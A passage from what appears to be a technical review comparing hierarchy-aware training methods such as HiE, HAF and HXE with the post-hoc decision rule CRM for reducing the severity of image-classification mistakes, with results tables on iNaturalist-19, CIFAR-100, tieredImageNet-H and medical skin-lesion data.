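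Indirect evidence is mixed. Valmadre's network trained on species put more pictures in the right broad group than a network trained on the groups themselves, so a second species network might supply better coarse probabilities than HiE's genus network. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) sorted pictures into two broad classes of four subclasses each and trained networks on either the broad or the fine labels. Fine labels gave better accuracy on the broad classes when there were few training images relative to the number of weights, and broad labels did better when there were many. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or roughly 60 for each training image in iNaturalist-19, which favours fine labels. But most of their networks had a single hidden layer with a few dozen neurons at most, so the comparison is loose.

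They also found that fine labels help least when the broad classes, such as animals and vehicles, are easy to separate without them. Genera may be harder to separate without species labels, which would again favour a species network.

Wallin and colleagues provide some support for complementary features. They found that networks trained on broad classes are better at recognising the broad group of an object whose exact class was missing from training. An unfamiliar cat breed may lack the markings that a breed classifier uses but still have the ears and tail of a cat. HiE's task is different because every test species also appears in training.

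*MEL* (2025) comes closest to the missing control. It builds ensembles for devices with limited computing power and tries training some of the member networks on coarse labels. With EfficientNet-B0 on tieredImageNet, coarse labels raised the ensemble's accuracy on the fine classes by 1.4%, but in other cases they lowered it slightly. This suggests that coarse training can add something beyond the usual benefit of ensembling, but *MEL* measured accuracy, so the effect on severity is still unknown.

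### Nine architectures and the cost of a second network

Jain and colleagues repeated the iNaturalist-19 experiment with nine types of network. HiE improved all of them, raising accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 points and lowering severity by 0.18 to 0.30. The table shows six of the nine.

| Network | Error: alone | with HiE | Severity: alone | with HiE | Distance@1: alone | with HiE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
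| MobileNet V3 | 54.14% | 53.34% | 2.89 | 2.69 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| ResNet-18 | 36.37% | 35.35% | 2.39 | 2.15 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.52% | 29.66% | 2.23 | 2.03 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-101 | 29.14% | 28.34% | 2.14 | 1.96 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| ViT (tiny) | 33.81% | 32.44% | 2.36 | 2.06 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Swin (tiny) | 24.92% | 24.26% | 2.10 | 1.88 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The gains don't shrink much as the networks get better, but all nine designs date from 2021 or earlier and are small by current standards.

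The table also allows a rough comparison at equal computation. A ResNet-50 takes about as much computation per picture as two ResNet-18s. It has a lower error than HiE with two ResNet-18s (30.5% against 35.4%) and a lower distance@1 (0.68 against 0.76), so the larger network is the better use of the computation. A ResNet-101 takes about as much computation as two ResNet-50s. Its error is half a point lower than that of HiE on ResNet-50, but its distance@1 is slightly higher (0.62 against 0.60). HiE therefore makes most sense for someone who already has the best single network available and has enough computation to run another. A better architecture can matter more than either using a larger network or adding HiE, since the Swin network alone has a lower distance@1 than HiE on any of the other eight networks.

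Lu and colleagues object that training several networks takes a lot of computation and scales badly to trees with many levels. In their runs on iNaturalist-19, their single-network method matched HiE's severity of 2.04, although HiE had a slightly lower error (28.6% against 29.0%). Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the extra network is HiE's main limitation, but say that methods with a classifier and additional losses for every level are harder to train. They suggest that future work could seek the same effect from one network.

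Lu and colleagues' runs also show that the gain in accuracy isn't universal:

| Data set | Error: cross-entropy | HiE | Severity: cross-entropy | HiE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist-19 | 29.34% | 28.57% | 2.29 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.15% | 21.37% | 2.35 | 2.20 |
| tieredImageNet-H | 26.37% | 27.22% | 6.95 | 6.85 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 20.65% | 21.34% | 2.12 | 2.06 |

On tieredImageNet-H, HiE made more mistakes than the baseline and distance@1 rose from 1.83 to 1.84, whereas Jain and colleagues had found improvements on both measures. The increase in error on FGVC-Aircraft is within the variation between runs. Group size may be one reason for the pattern. A genus in iNaturalist-19 has 14 species on average and a parent in CIFAR-100 has 5 classes, but a parent in tieredImageNet-H has only 3 and an aircraft family fewer than 2. With such small groups, the coarse task is nearly as hard as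 the fine one, so the coarse network's predictions are less reliable.

### Adding networks for higher levels

HiE can include more levels of the hierarchy by training a separate network for each level and multiplying a class's probability by that of every group above it. On iNaturalist-19, adding a third network for the level above genus lowered severity from 2.15 to 2.09 and raised accuracy from 64.65% to 64.72%. With seven networks, severity rose back to 2.14 and accuracy fell to 64.44%, below its two-network value. Only distance@20, the measure for the longest shortlist, continued to improve, falling from 2.19 with two networks to 1.89 with seven.

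Jain and colleagues explain that the top three levels have only 3, 4 and 9 groups, so knowing the group does little to narrow down the species. Repeated counting may also contribute, because each additional network counts the same broad distinctions again. Either way, two or three networks are enough for single answers, which weakens the objection about deep trees.

### When fine labels are scarce

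A volunteer may recognise a butterfly that only a specialist can identify to species, so coarse labels are often cheaper. Jain and colleagues simulated this on iNaturalist-19 by keeping the genus labels of all 187,385 training images but only 100, 50, 25 or 10 species labels per class. The coarse network now has far more labelled images than the fine one, and HiE helps more as species labels become scarcer. With 100 labels per class, it raised accuracy from 53.90% to 56.95% and lowered severity from 2.55 to 2.07. With 10, the gains were much larger, but a single network can also learn from the genus labels:

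| Training with 10 species labels per class | Accuracy | Mistake severity | Distance@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 24.79% | 3.12 | 2.34 |
| Species labels only, with HiE | 33.33% | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| Species and genus labels in one network | 51.36% | 2.54 | 1.23 |
| Species and genus labels, with HiE | 54.92% | 2.05 | 0.92 |

Training one network on both species and genus labels more than doubles its accuracy, and HiE's accuracy is far lower. HiE makes many more mistakes than the jointly trained network, but most are mild, so its severity is much lower and its distance@1 is practically the same. Combining the two methods gives the best accuracy and the lowest distance@1. So when there are too few labels to train the species network well, the genus labels are more useful for training that network than for training only a second one, and adding HiE afterwards still gives a clear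 improvement.

The highest accuracy with 10 labels per class was 55.13%, which is 87% of the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on all the species labels. This result also used self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from unlabelled pictures. Ten labels for each of 1,010 species make 10,100 expert annotations, which is 5.4% of the full 187,385, although Jain and colleagues report 0.5%.

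The images that kept their species labels were a random sample, but in real collections they may not be. *Arbor* (2026) assembles a test from iNaturalist observations that the volunteer community could identify only to genus. These images may be blurred, or may show species that are hard to tell apart or missing from the list of classes, so a coarse network trained on them could be less useful than one trained on a random sample.

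## Training method against decision rule: the direct comparisons

An engineer whose classifier makes severe mistakes can retrain it, or keep it and apply conditional risk minimisation (CRM). Karthik and colleagues compared these options in 2021, but applied CRM only to the plain network. A year later, Garg and colleagues trained a network with each of the main methods and scored most of the networks twice, once choosing the most probable class and once using CRM. Scoring the same network both ways separates the effects of the training and the decision rule, and shows whether combining them helps.

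### The two-way experiment

Garg and colleagues ran every method in one codebase and retuned each one instead of copying settings from earlier papers. On iNaturalist-19 and tieredImageNet-H, every method used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with an extra layer of 600 units. On CIFAR-100, they used a small WideResNet-28-2. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

CRM doesn't change the weights, so the scores with and without it come from the same networks, and chance differences between training runs mostly cancel out. A comparison between two training methods uses separately trained networks, so these differences can affect the result.

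Few of the training methods reached the baseline's accuracy, and on iNaturalist-19 only Hierarchy Aware Features (HAF) did. The next best, which divides the feature vector among the levels of the tree, was 0.8 points behind, and hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) and soft labels were at least 5 points behind. HAF is the only training method that reached the baseline's accuracy on all three data sets, so it gives the cleanest comparison with CRM.

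| | Baseline | Baseline + CRM | HAF | HAF + CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **iNaturalist-19** | | | | |
| Top-1 error | 36.44% | 36.51% | 36.40% | 36.48% |
| Mistake severity | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.28 | 2.25 |
| Distance@20 | 3.25 | 1.86 | 2.55 | 1.84 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Top-1 error | 22.27% | 22.23% | 22.27% | 22.31% |
| Mistake severity | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.24 | 2.23 |
| Distance@20 | 3.17 | 2.18 | 2.64 | 2.17 |
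| **tieredImageNet-H** | | | | |
| Top-1 error | 30.60% | 30.67% | 30.50% | 30.63% |
| Mistake severity | 7.05 | 6.99 | 7.03 | 6.97 |
| Distance@20 | 7.17 | 6.11 | 6.99 | 6.11 |

For single answers, HAF beats CRM on two of the three data sets. It lowers severity by 0.11 on both iNaturalist-19 and CIFAR-100, where CRM lowers it by 0.06 and 0.04. On tieredImageNet-H, CRM lowers severity by 0.06 and HAF by 0.02, which is no more than the variation between HAF's runs.

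The gains from HAF and CRM overlap. On iNaturalist-19, CRM lowers the baseline's severity by 0.06 but HAF's by only 0.03. On CIFAR-100, it lowers HAF's by only 0.01. Presumably HAF has already moved some of the uncertain pictures into the right group, which leaves CRM less to correct.

### Counting the mistakes and their total height

The error rates in the table aren't exactly equal, so it is safer to look at the number of mistakes and their total LCA height separately.

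| | CIFAR-100: mistakes | Total height | Change | iNaturalist-19: mistakes | Total height | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,227 | 5,243 | – | 14,846 | 35,458 | – |
| Baseline + CRM | 2,223 | about 5,130 | −2.2% | 14,872 | about 34,750 | −2.0% |
| Divided features | 2,194 | 5,081 | −3.1% | 15,168 | 34,632 | −2.3% |
| HAF | 2,227 | 4,993 | −4.8% | about 14,830 | 33,732 | −4.9% |
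| HAF + CRM | 2,231 | 4,970 | −5.2% | 14,859 | 33,446 | −5.7% |

Some of the percentages Garg and colleagues report don't match their counts, so most of the changes above are recalculated. They report HAF's reduction on iNaturalist-19 as 4.54%, but their totals give 4.87%. For HAF with CRM on CIFAR-100, they report 5.02%, but their totals give 5.20%. They also list 14,859 mistakes for HAF both with and without CRM, although its error of 36.40% corresponds to about 14,830. The two approximate totals for the baseline with CRM are calculated from the reductions stated in their text.

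In that text, the reduction is 5.68% for HAF with CRM and 2% for the baseline with CRM. Both figures include CRM, so the difference of about 3.7 points comes from HAF. Adding CRM to a network trained with HAF contributes another 0.8 points on iNaturalist-19 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100.

Divided features, another training method, also do well with CRM. On CIFAR-100, the combination had an error of 21.92% and a severity of 2.27, which works out at 2,192 mistakes with a total height of about 4,980. HAF with CRM had almost the same total but 39 more mistakes. Its severity was lower, at 2.23, only because the total was divided by more mistakes. On iNaturalist-19, though, HAF with CRM was clearly better on both measures.

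The accuracies at each level of the iNaturalist-19 tree reveal which mistakes changed:

| Share of all test pictures | Baseline | Baseline + CRM | HAF | HAF + CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of height 1 | 21.6% | 22.1% | 22.4% | 22.7% |
| Mistakes of height 2 to 4 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Mistakes of height 5 to 7 | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 4.0% |

A mistake of height 5 or more confuses two biological classes, such as labelling a bird as a reptile. The baseline makes about 1,970 of these mistakes on 40,737 pictures. CRM removes about 110 of them, HAF about 285, and the two together about 325. Mistakes within a genus become more common, so on balance both methods replace severe mistakes with mild ones and add almost no correct answers.

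HAF probably makes mistakes less severe than CRM does because CRM can't change an answer that has more than half the probability. If a network confidently mistakes a bird for a reptile, CRM will keep that answer, but different training may lead the network to a different one.

### The shortlist belongs to CRM

For longer lists of answers, CRM does better than HAF on all three datasets. CRM cuts the baseline's distance@20 by 43% on iNaturalist-19, 31% on CIFAR-100 and 15% on tieredImageNet-H, while HAF cuts it by 22%, 17% and 3% respectively.

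The training method makes little difference once CRM ranks the classes. HAF with CRM lowers distance@20 relative to the baseline with CRM by 0.02 on iNaturalist-19, 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and nothing on tieredImageNet-H. HXE with α = 0.1 and soft labels with β = 30 also score 6.11 on tieredImageNet-H. When a network is confident, CRM fills the list with the classes closest to its top answer in the tree, so the tree determines nearly all of the list. There is also little left to gain. Sani and Anand calculated that the best possible distance@20 on CIFAR-100 is 2.06, and a plain network with CRM already reaches 2.18.

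Even if a training method in another paper has a much lower distance@20 than plain cross-entropy, it may offer no benefit over CRM, which requires no retraining.

### When CRM makes a hierarchy-trained network worse

CRM isn't safe to apply to every network. The next table gives each model's figures before and after CRM. The figures come from Garg and colleagues, except in the last row, where Jain and colleagues added the results with CRM.

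| Training | iNaturalist-19: error | Severity | tieredImageNet-H: error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HXE, α = 0.1 | 41.48 → 41.47% | 2.41 → 2.38 | 30.72 → 30.80% | 7.00 → 6.95 |
| HXE, α = 0.6 | 45.45 → 45.60% | 2.24 → 2.21 | 34.50 → 34.68% | 6.73 → 6.69 |
| Divided features | 37.23 → 37.31% | 2.28 → 2.24 | 33.46 → 33.73% | 6.99 → 6.93 |
| Conditional softmax | 44.37 → 45.17% | 2.42 → 2.43 | 33.37 → 33.98% | 7.02 → 6.99 |
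| Soft labels, β = 30 | 41.67 → 41.99% | 2.32 → 2.31 | 30.53 → 30.69% | 7.05 → 6.99 |
| Soft labels, β = 4 | 74.70 → 77.34% | 1.82 → 2.06 | 38.99 → 82.72% | 6.60 → 7.54 |
| Points on a sphere | 62.63 → 75.61% | 1.99 → 4.62 | 39.73 → 83.55% | 6.80 → 11.94 |

CRM affects HXE much as it affects the baseline. This fits the theory, since an ideal HXE network outputs the true posterior, which CRM requires.

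On tieredImageNet-H, CRM more than doubles the error of a model trained with soft labels at β = 4. Garg and colleagues attribute this to flat target distributions, which produce low-confidence predictions. But on CIFAR-100, CRM raises the same method's error only from 32.15% to 32.73%, so flat targets alone don't explain the increase, and the shape of the tree also matters.

To see why, enlarge the running example so that the tree has the same two vehicles but 150 plants. With β = 4, the target for a perfectly clear picture of a bus gives bus 0.258, car 0.035 and each plant only 0.005. But there are 150 plants, so together they get 0.708. A network that has learned this target exactly still ranks bus first by a huge margin. CRM adds up the costs:

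- answering "bus" has a risk of 0.035 × 1 + 0.708 × 2 = 1.45
- answering with any one plant has a risk of about 0.703 × 1 + 0.293 × 2 = 1.29

CRM therefore predicts a plant, even though the network was not actually uncertain about the picture. Soft labels had already spread the probability over the tree, and CRM treats that spread as real uncertainty. It picks from the large group because that group has so many members. This can't happen for a clear picture in a tree whose groups are all the same size. The CIFAR-100 tree is fairly even, with five classes in every lowest group, but the tieredImageNet-H tree is lopsided.

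The accuracies by level are consistent with this explanation. With CRM, the soft-label network on tieredImageNet-H still picks the right top-level group for 94.6% of pictures, but it picks the right fifth-level group for only 42.4%, down from 75.8%. The predicted class is therefore usually in the right broad group but often in the wrong branch of it. Since the soft-label targets are known, an engineer could in principle calculate the posterior that would have produced the network's output and give that to CRM instead.

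The network trained towards points on a sphere does even worse, possibly because of the inputs given to the rule. After CRM, its severity on tieredImageNet-H is 11.94, close to the height of the whole tree, and its distance@1 is 11.92. Error is distance@1 divided by severity, so these figures imply an error of about 99.8%, which contradicts the printed 83.55%. One would expect such a high severity and distance@1 if the rule gave the same, very isolated class for every picture. CRM should avoid such a class, but it would choose one if its inputs were mostly negative similarity scores instead of probabilities, because it would then favour the largest distances.

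That is a guess, but the failure doesn't seem inherent in the method. In *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, CRM shortened the average path from 5.66 to 4.54 for a network of the same kind on the same data set.

Labelled validation images are enough to check for these failures. CRM picks the answer with the lowest expected distance@1 under the network's own probabilities, so if CRM raises the measured distance@1, those probabilities are wrong in a way that affects the decision. Soft labels with β = 4 fail this check on all three data sets. The conditional softmax fails it on iNaturalist-19 (distance@1 rises from 1.08 to 1.10) and tieredImageNet-H (2.34 to 2.38). *To Each Metric Its Decoding* also reports a slight increase in the conditional softmax's average path on both data sets.

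### How the optimiser changed the verdict on HXE and soft labels

In 2020, HXE and soft labels at mild settings matched the baseline's error on iNaturalist-19 and made slightly milder mistakes. Two years later they were far behind:

| iNaturalist-19 | 2020: error | Severity | 2022: error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.04% | 2.43 | 36.44% | 2.39 |
| HXE, α = 0.1 | 44.01% | 2.33 | 41.48% | 2.41 |
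| Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.00% | 2.35 | 41.67% | 2.32 |

The formulas hadn't changed. For the 2020 figures, Bertinetto and colleagues trained every method with Adam, an algorithm that updates the weights using a step size adapted to each one. Garg and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent, with a higher learning rate for the last layers, worked much better for cross-entropy. They used it for most methods but kept Adam for HXE and soft labels, which they report did best with it. The baseline's error fell by 7.6 points, HXE's by 2.5 and that of soft labels by 2.3.

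The losses themselves probably don't explain the five-point increase in error. On CIFAR-100, soft labels with β = 30 put about 99% of the target on the true class, so training with them is almost the same as ordinary training. Yet the soft-label network had an error of 26.99%, against 22.27% for the baseline.

An experiment by Karthik and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On iNaturalist-19, they raised β as high as 200. At that value, each wrong species gets less than a trillionth of the target, so the loss is almost identical to cross-entropy. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 59.6% for their cross-entropy network. The 0.8-point difference must therefore come from chance or an implementation detail.

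tieredImageNet-H provides a fairer test, because there Garg and colleagues trained every method with Adam at the same learning rate. The gap disappears. HXE with α = 0.1 has an error of 30.72% and soft labels with β = 30 have 30.53%, against 30.60% for the baseline. HXE's mistakes are also very slightly milder (7.00 against 7.05), about as much of an improvement as CRM gives.

*To Each Metric Its Decoding* fine-tuned its networks much as the 2020 experiment did, and HXE again did well. On iNaturalist-19, the HXE network with α = 0.1 had a shorter average path without CRM (1.88) than the cross-entropy network had with CRM (1.91). So whether a mild HXE beats CRM on this data set depends on how thoroughly the baseline was tuned. In practice, the stronger baseline matters, since anyone can use the better recipe. But the 2022 tables are weak evidence against the idea behind HXE.

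### Which results are independent

The literature contains fewer separate comparisons than it seems to. Jain and colleagues' iNaturalist-19 table repeats the rows of Garg and colleagues to the last digit, including the standard deviations. Both tables also contain what must be the same misprint. For HXE with α = 0.6 and CRM, they give a distance@20 of 1.40 ± 0.004, which is the distance@5 from the neighbouring column. The repeated rows therefore count as one experiment.

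On tieredImageNet-H most rows are also the same, but the baseline's error is 30.64% instead of 30.60%, and its severity is 7.07 instead of 7.05. The baseline's standard deviations are still identical in all five columns. Jain and colleagues describe five training runs from scratch, whereas the earlier networks were pretrained and had three runs each. Such different experiments would be unlikely to produce the same five standard deviations, so it is safer not to treat this baseline as a replication.

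Sani and Anand, who also co-wrote the HAF paper, reuse earlier results too. They mark them with an asterisk, but the soft-label rows in their iNaturalist-19 table are the 2022 results with CRM already applied, and they come from a ResNet-18, while the surrounding rows come from a ResNet-50. The table therefore makes soft labels look worse than a like-for-like test would.

Jain and colleagues report new results for CRM with nine types of network on iNaturalist-19. CRM lowered severity for all nine, by 0.03 to 0.10, and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The reduction in severity was largest for the least accurate network, MobileNet V3 (2.89 to 2.79), and smallest for ResNet-101 (2.14 to 2.11). HiE, which uses a second network, lowered severity more than CRM in all nine cases.

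Their experiments with few species labels continue this trend. With only 10 labelled pictures per species, CRM lowered severity from 3.12 to 2.98 and raised accuracy from 24.79% to 25.17%. CRM can raise accuracy only when the network's probabilities are wrong, so here the tree partly made up for those errors.

Training helped far more than the decision rule in that experiment. CRM lowered distance@1 from 2.34 to 2.23, while training on the genus labels as well lowered it to 1.23, and adding CRM to that lowered it to 1.20. The comparison is uneven because the plain network never saw the genus labels, but a decision rule can't learn from such labels even when they exist.

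### Comparisons from 2025

Lu and colleagues, who developed neither CRM nor HAF, reran both on CIFAR-100 and FGVC-Aircraft, along with Liang and Davis's fixed frame. Sani and Anand make a similar comparison on iNaturalist-19 with a ResNet-50.

| | Top-1 error | Mistake severity | Distance@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** (Lu and colleagues) | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 22.15% | 2.35 | 3.18 |
| Cross-entropy + CRM | 22.20% | 2.31 | 2.20 |
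| HAF | 22.49% | 2.24 | 2.64 |
| Fixed frame | 22.29% | 2.21 | 2.18 |
| **FGVC-Aircraft** (Lu and colleagues) | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 20.65% | 2.12 | 2.67 |
| Cross-entropy + CRM | 20.43% | 2.08 | 2.44 |
| HAF | 26.32% | 2.53 | 2.61 |
| Fixed frame | 19.48% | 2.01 | 2.45 |
| **iNaturalist-19** (Sani and Anand) | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 29.14% | 2.23 | 3.37 |
| Cross-entropy + CRM | 29.33% | 2.16 | 1.75 |
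| HAF | 29.04% | 2.15 | 2.67 |
| Fixed frame | 28.87% | 2.05 | 1.74 |

Sani and Anand label the CRM row for iNaturalist-19 "HXE+CRM", but it is almost certainly cross-entropy with CRM. Their CIFAR-100 table has a row with the same label and an error of 22.4%, whereas HXE with CRM had an error of at least 28% on that dataset in 2022. Both rows also match how CRM behaves on a plain network, with accuracy within about 0.2 points of the cross-entropy baseline, slightly lower severity and a much lower distance@20.

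The CIFAR-100 results closely match those of 2022. CRM again lowers severity by 0.04 and HAF by 0.11, though HAF's error is a third of a point higher this time. On iNaturalist-19, HAF loses its lead with the change to a ResNet-50, and its severity is almost the same as CRM's (2.15 against 2.16). On aircraft, HAF is much worse than plain cross-entropy.

The fixed frame is a stronger competitor to CRM, with severity 0.07 to 0.11 lower on all three data sets and practically the same distance@20. On iNaturalist-19 it lowers the total height of the mistakes by about 9%, compared with 2.5% for CRM. On aircraft its error is also about a point lower, but errors there vary by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs, so this difference may be chance. These tables include CRM only on the plain network. Judging by the HAF results, adding CRM to the frame would probably help little.

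Lu and colleagues' method has the lowest severity in both of their comparisons, but it includes a version of CRM, so these results can't show whether training or the decision rule reduces severity more.

### New training methods without a CRM baseline

Other recent results would be easier to interpret if they included CRM. Hier-COS, Sani and Anand's method, stands out mainly for how it orders the runners-up. On iNaturalist-19, its preference score for the top 20 is 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the fixed frame and only 0.08 for cross-entropy. Sani and Anand don't report this score for CRM. CRM orders a confident network's runners-up by their distance in the tree, so it might well come close to Hier-COS, in which case cross-entropy's 0.08 is the wrong baseline.

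Their tests with a frozen vision transformer and on aircraft also lack a comparison with CRM. The transformer's drop in distance@20, from 2.61 to 1.61, is measured only against plain cross-entropy. In the ResNet-50 test on the same species, CRM alone lowered distance@20 from 3.37 to 1.75, so it may have been able to produce much of the transformer's gain without any extra training.

Chan and colleagues compare eight ways of training on the NABirds photographs, from standard cross-entropy to hierarchy-aware losses. Their own loss with label smoothing was the most accurate for four of the six networks. The comparison includes soft labels but no decision rule, so it doesn't show whether a network trained with the new loss makes milder mistakes than a cross-entropy network with CRM.

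*H²EDL* argues that the loss used to train a flat softmax doesn't distinguish a near miss from a distant one, so the network's wrong answers can fall outside the right broad group, especially when there are many classes. Consistent with this, the method's advantage over flat cross-entropy was larger on the aircraft types than on its other data set, which has fewer classes. The argument applies to a flat network that answers with its most probable class. CRM also moves uncertain answers towards the right group, so the relevant question is how much of the advantage remains when the flat network uses CRM.

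The most striking recent result comes from microscopic algae. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares a network trained only on species with one that predicts class, order, family, genus and species. Each misclassified exactly 67 of 219 test pictures, so the comparison is at equal accuracy without any adjustment:

| Mistakes by taxonomic distance | Species only | All five levels |
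|---|---|---|
| Same genus | 45 | 62 |
| Same family | 1 | 0 |
| Same order | 3 | 2 |
| Same class | 15 | 2 |
| Different class | 3 | 1 |
| *Average distance per mistake* | 1.96 | 1.21 |

The hierarchical network made 5 mistakes outside the right genus, compared with 22 for the flat network. The total distance fell by 38%, far more than any training method achieved on the larger benchmarks at equal accuracy. The test set is tiny, so the difference of 17 pictures could shrink if the experiment were repeated, but it is too large to dismiss as noise.

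The distance analysis covers only these two networks, so it does not show how much CRM would have improved the flat one. On the larger benchmarks, CRM lowered the total height by only 2% to 3%. It would have to do far better here to close the gap, and it could change only those of the 22 answers that the flat network gave a probability of 50% or less.

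## Unreliable hierarchies, unequal costs and newer models

The comparisons so far assume that the tree is correct, that the severity it assigns to each mistake stays fixed, and that a mistake is equally bad in both directions. In practice, trees contain errors, users change their minds about what matters, and missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. These problems affect the two approaches differently because a network trained on the hierarchy has to learn it from images, while a decision rule only looks it up in a table.

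### Shuffled trees

To test how much a tree's content matters, Bertinetto and colleagues randomised its nodes and repeated their HXE and soft-label experiments, measuring distances on the random tree. On iNaturalist-19, mistake severity and distance@20 were far worse than with the real taxonomy, and the trend on tieredImageNet-H was similar.

The test itself accounts for part of this result. Networks mostly confuse species that look alike, and a random tree scatters those species over distant branches. If all 72 genera were equally large, a species and its closest lookalike would share a genus in the random tree only about 1.3% of the time. An unchanged set of mistakes would therefore score badly. Training could in principle have compensated by teaching the network to confuse species that the random tree puts together, but it didn't. Bertinetto and colleagues conclude that the data limit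 which relationships an engineer can impose on a network.

More surprisingly, top-1 error was lower with the random tree than with the real one at several settings of α and β. The paper's speculative explanation is that a hierarchy tied to visual features stops the network from exploiting correlations that lower the error but generalise poorly.

The formulas suggest a simpler explanation. With α = 0.5, HXE weights the first step down the iNaturalist-19 tree 20 times as heavily as the last. Two similar species usually separate at the last step in the real taxonomy, so the loss puts little weight on the hardest distinctions. A random tree usually separates them higher up, where the weight is larger.

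Soft labels have a similar effect. Suppose that 60% of similar-looking pictures show species A and 40% show species B. At β = 10, the target gives a sibling 24% as much probability as the true species, and a distant species almost none. The ideal network's outputs for A and B therefore differ by about a third more if the tree puts the two species far apart than if it makes them siblings, which makes A easier to pick out.

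Karthik and colleagues shuffled the classes among the leaves of the tree without changing its shape. With the shuffled tree, CRM had much lower distance@k than all the training-time methods, and its accuracy stayed high. They argue that training on an unreliable tree pushes a network to fit that tree and may lead it to make more mistakes. If the tree puts cats closer to people than to dogs, for example, the network may fail to learn good features for any of them.

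This is compatible with the lower error Bertinetto and colleagues found, because they compared the same loss on two trees. A network could be more accurate with a random tree than with the real one and still be less accurate than a network trained with plain cross-entropy.

CRM's success on a shuffled tree is weak evidence that its lists are useful. When costs are symmetric, the rule keeps any top answer with more than half the probability, as proved earlier, and reorders the other classes using the cost table. Suppose a network gives bus 0.90, rose 0.06, car 0.03 and sunflower 0.01, and the shuffled tree pairs bus with sunflower and rose with car. The expected costs are then 0.19 for bus, 1.08 for sunflower, 1.85 for rose and 1.88 for car. Sunflower takes second place although it is the least probable class. This lowers distance@2 on the shuffled tree, but sunflower is not a useful second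 suggestion for someone looking for a bus.

Both experiments shuffle the whole tree, while a real tree is more likely to have a few classes in the wrong place, as WordNet does with tuna. With CRM, a misplaced class does limited damage to single answers because it matters only when the classifier is uncertain about a picture, and an engineer can correct the table in minutes. A network trained on the faulty tree, however, may have learned features that reflect the mistake.

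### When the costs change

The same difference matters when the tree is correct but the classifier's purpose changes. A wildlife project might first use a classifier to count species and later use it to warn of dangerous animals. CRM needs only a new cost table. If the project stored the probabilities, it can revise old predictions without running the network again. It can also use one network with two cost tables to serve both purposes.

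A hierarchical loss fixes the penalty for each kind of mistake during training, so changing the penalties requires retraining. If nobody knows the right penalties in advance, finding them takes repeated training runs. *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, a 2026 method for medical images, has one penalty for false alarms and another for missed cancers. For a new disease, the paper recommends setting the penalty for a miss according to how dangerous the disease is, then tuning the false-alarm penalty on validation images until the number of false alarms is tolerable, which requires retraining the network for each value tried.

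Retraining takes less compute when most of the network stays frozen, as in some of the recent methods below. Unlike a new misclassification cost, a new class requires more training for both training-time methods and post-hoc rules, because a plain classifier has no output for it.

Someone also has to supply the costs, and a full table for 1,010 species has more than a million entries off the diagonal. A tree can fill these in automatically, but only with symmetric values. A practical compromise is to set separate costs for mistakes between a few broad groups, such as benign and malignant, and to treat all mistakes within a group alike.

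### Unequal costs in the two directions

Suppose a network gives a skin lesion a probability of 0.6 of being benign and 0.4 of being a melanoma, and that missing a melanoma costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The expected costs are:

- answering "benign": 0.4 × 10 = 4.0
- answering "melanoma": 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

CRM predicts "melanoma" even though "benign" has more than half the probability, because the 0.5 limit holds only for symmetric costs. With these costs, CRM predicts "melanoma" whenever the probability of melanoma is above 1/11 (about 9%), so it can overturn a "benign" prediction to which the network assigns 90% probability.

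This removes CRM's main weakness, its inability to change confident answers. But the decision now depends on small probabilities, which a network may estimate badly. Suppose an overconfident network gives melanoma a probability of 5%, which is below the threshold. If the right temperature is 2, the corrected probability is 19% and the answer changes to "melanoma". Calibration therefore matters even more with unequal costs, and the usual calibration error can miss the problem because it is computed only from the top class.

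*Risk-Calibrated Learning* builds the asymmetry into the loss by multiplying the cross-entropy for a picture by α when the network mistakes a benign case for a malignant one, and by β when it makes the opposite mistake. (These are not the α of HXE and the β of soft labels.) One of its tests uses ISIC 2018, a collection of skin photographs with seven diagnoses, three of which count as malignant. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50. The macro-F1 score combines precision and recall for each diagnosis and averages over the diagnoses, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The threshold column gives α / (α + β), the threshold CRM would use if α and β were its costs.

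| Training | Threshold for "malignant" under CRM | Malignant lesions missed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 39.09% | 0.649 |
| α = 10, β = 10 | 0.50 | 32.57% | 0.650 |
| α = 5, β = 20 | 0.20 | 18.24% | 0.595 |
| α = 1, β = 20 | 0.05 | 3.58% | 0.455 |

As the threshold falls, the network misses fewer cancers but gets worse at identifying the exact diagnosis. Lowering the threshold on an ordinary network would have a similar effect. The experiment's baselines don't include a decision rule, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement required special training.

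The published counts leave it unclear how much accuracy is lost with the recommended setting (α = 5, β = 20). With this setting, the classifier missed 56 cancers and raised 252 false alarms, compared with 121 and 176 for a network trained with focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples. Mistakes within a group fell from 113 to 109. The total therefore rose by 7 mistakes, too few to explain the reported fall in accuracy from 80.9% to 76.1% on a test set with about 307 malignant lesions.

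### A correction that made fewer mistakes but missed more cancers

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also tried correcting a network after training. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) adds two small decision-tree classifiers whose only input is the network's probabilities. The first predicts whether the network's answer is wrong. If it predicts an error, the second predicts whether that error confuses benign with malignant. If so, the system switches to the most probable class in the other category. The correction takes 0.1 milliseconds per picture and leaves the original network unchanged.

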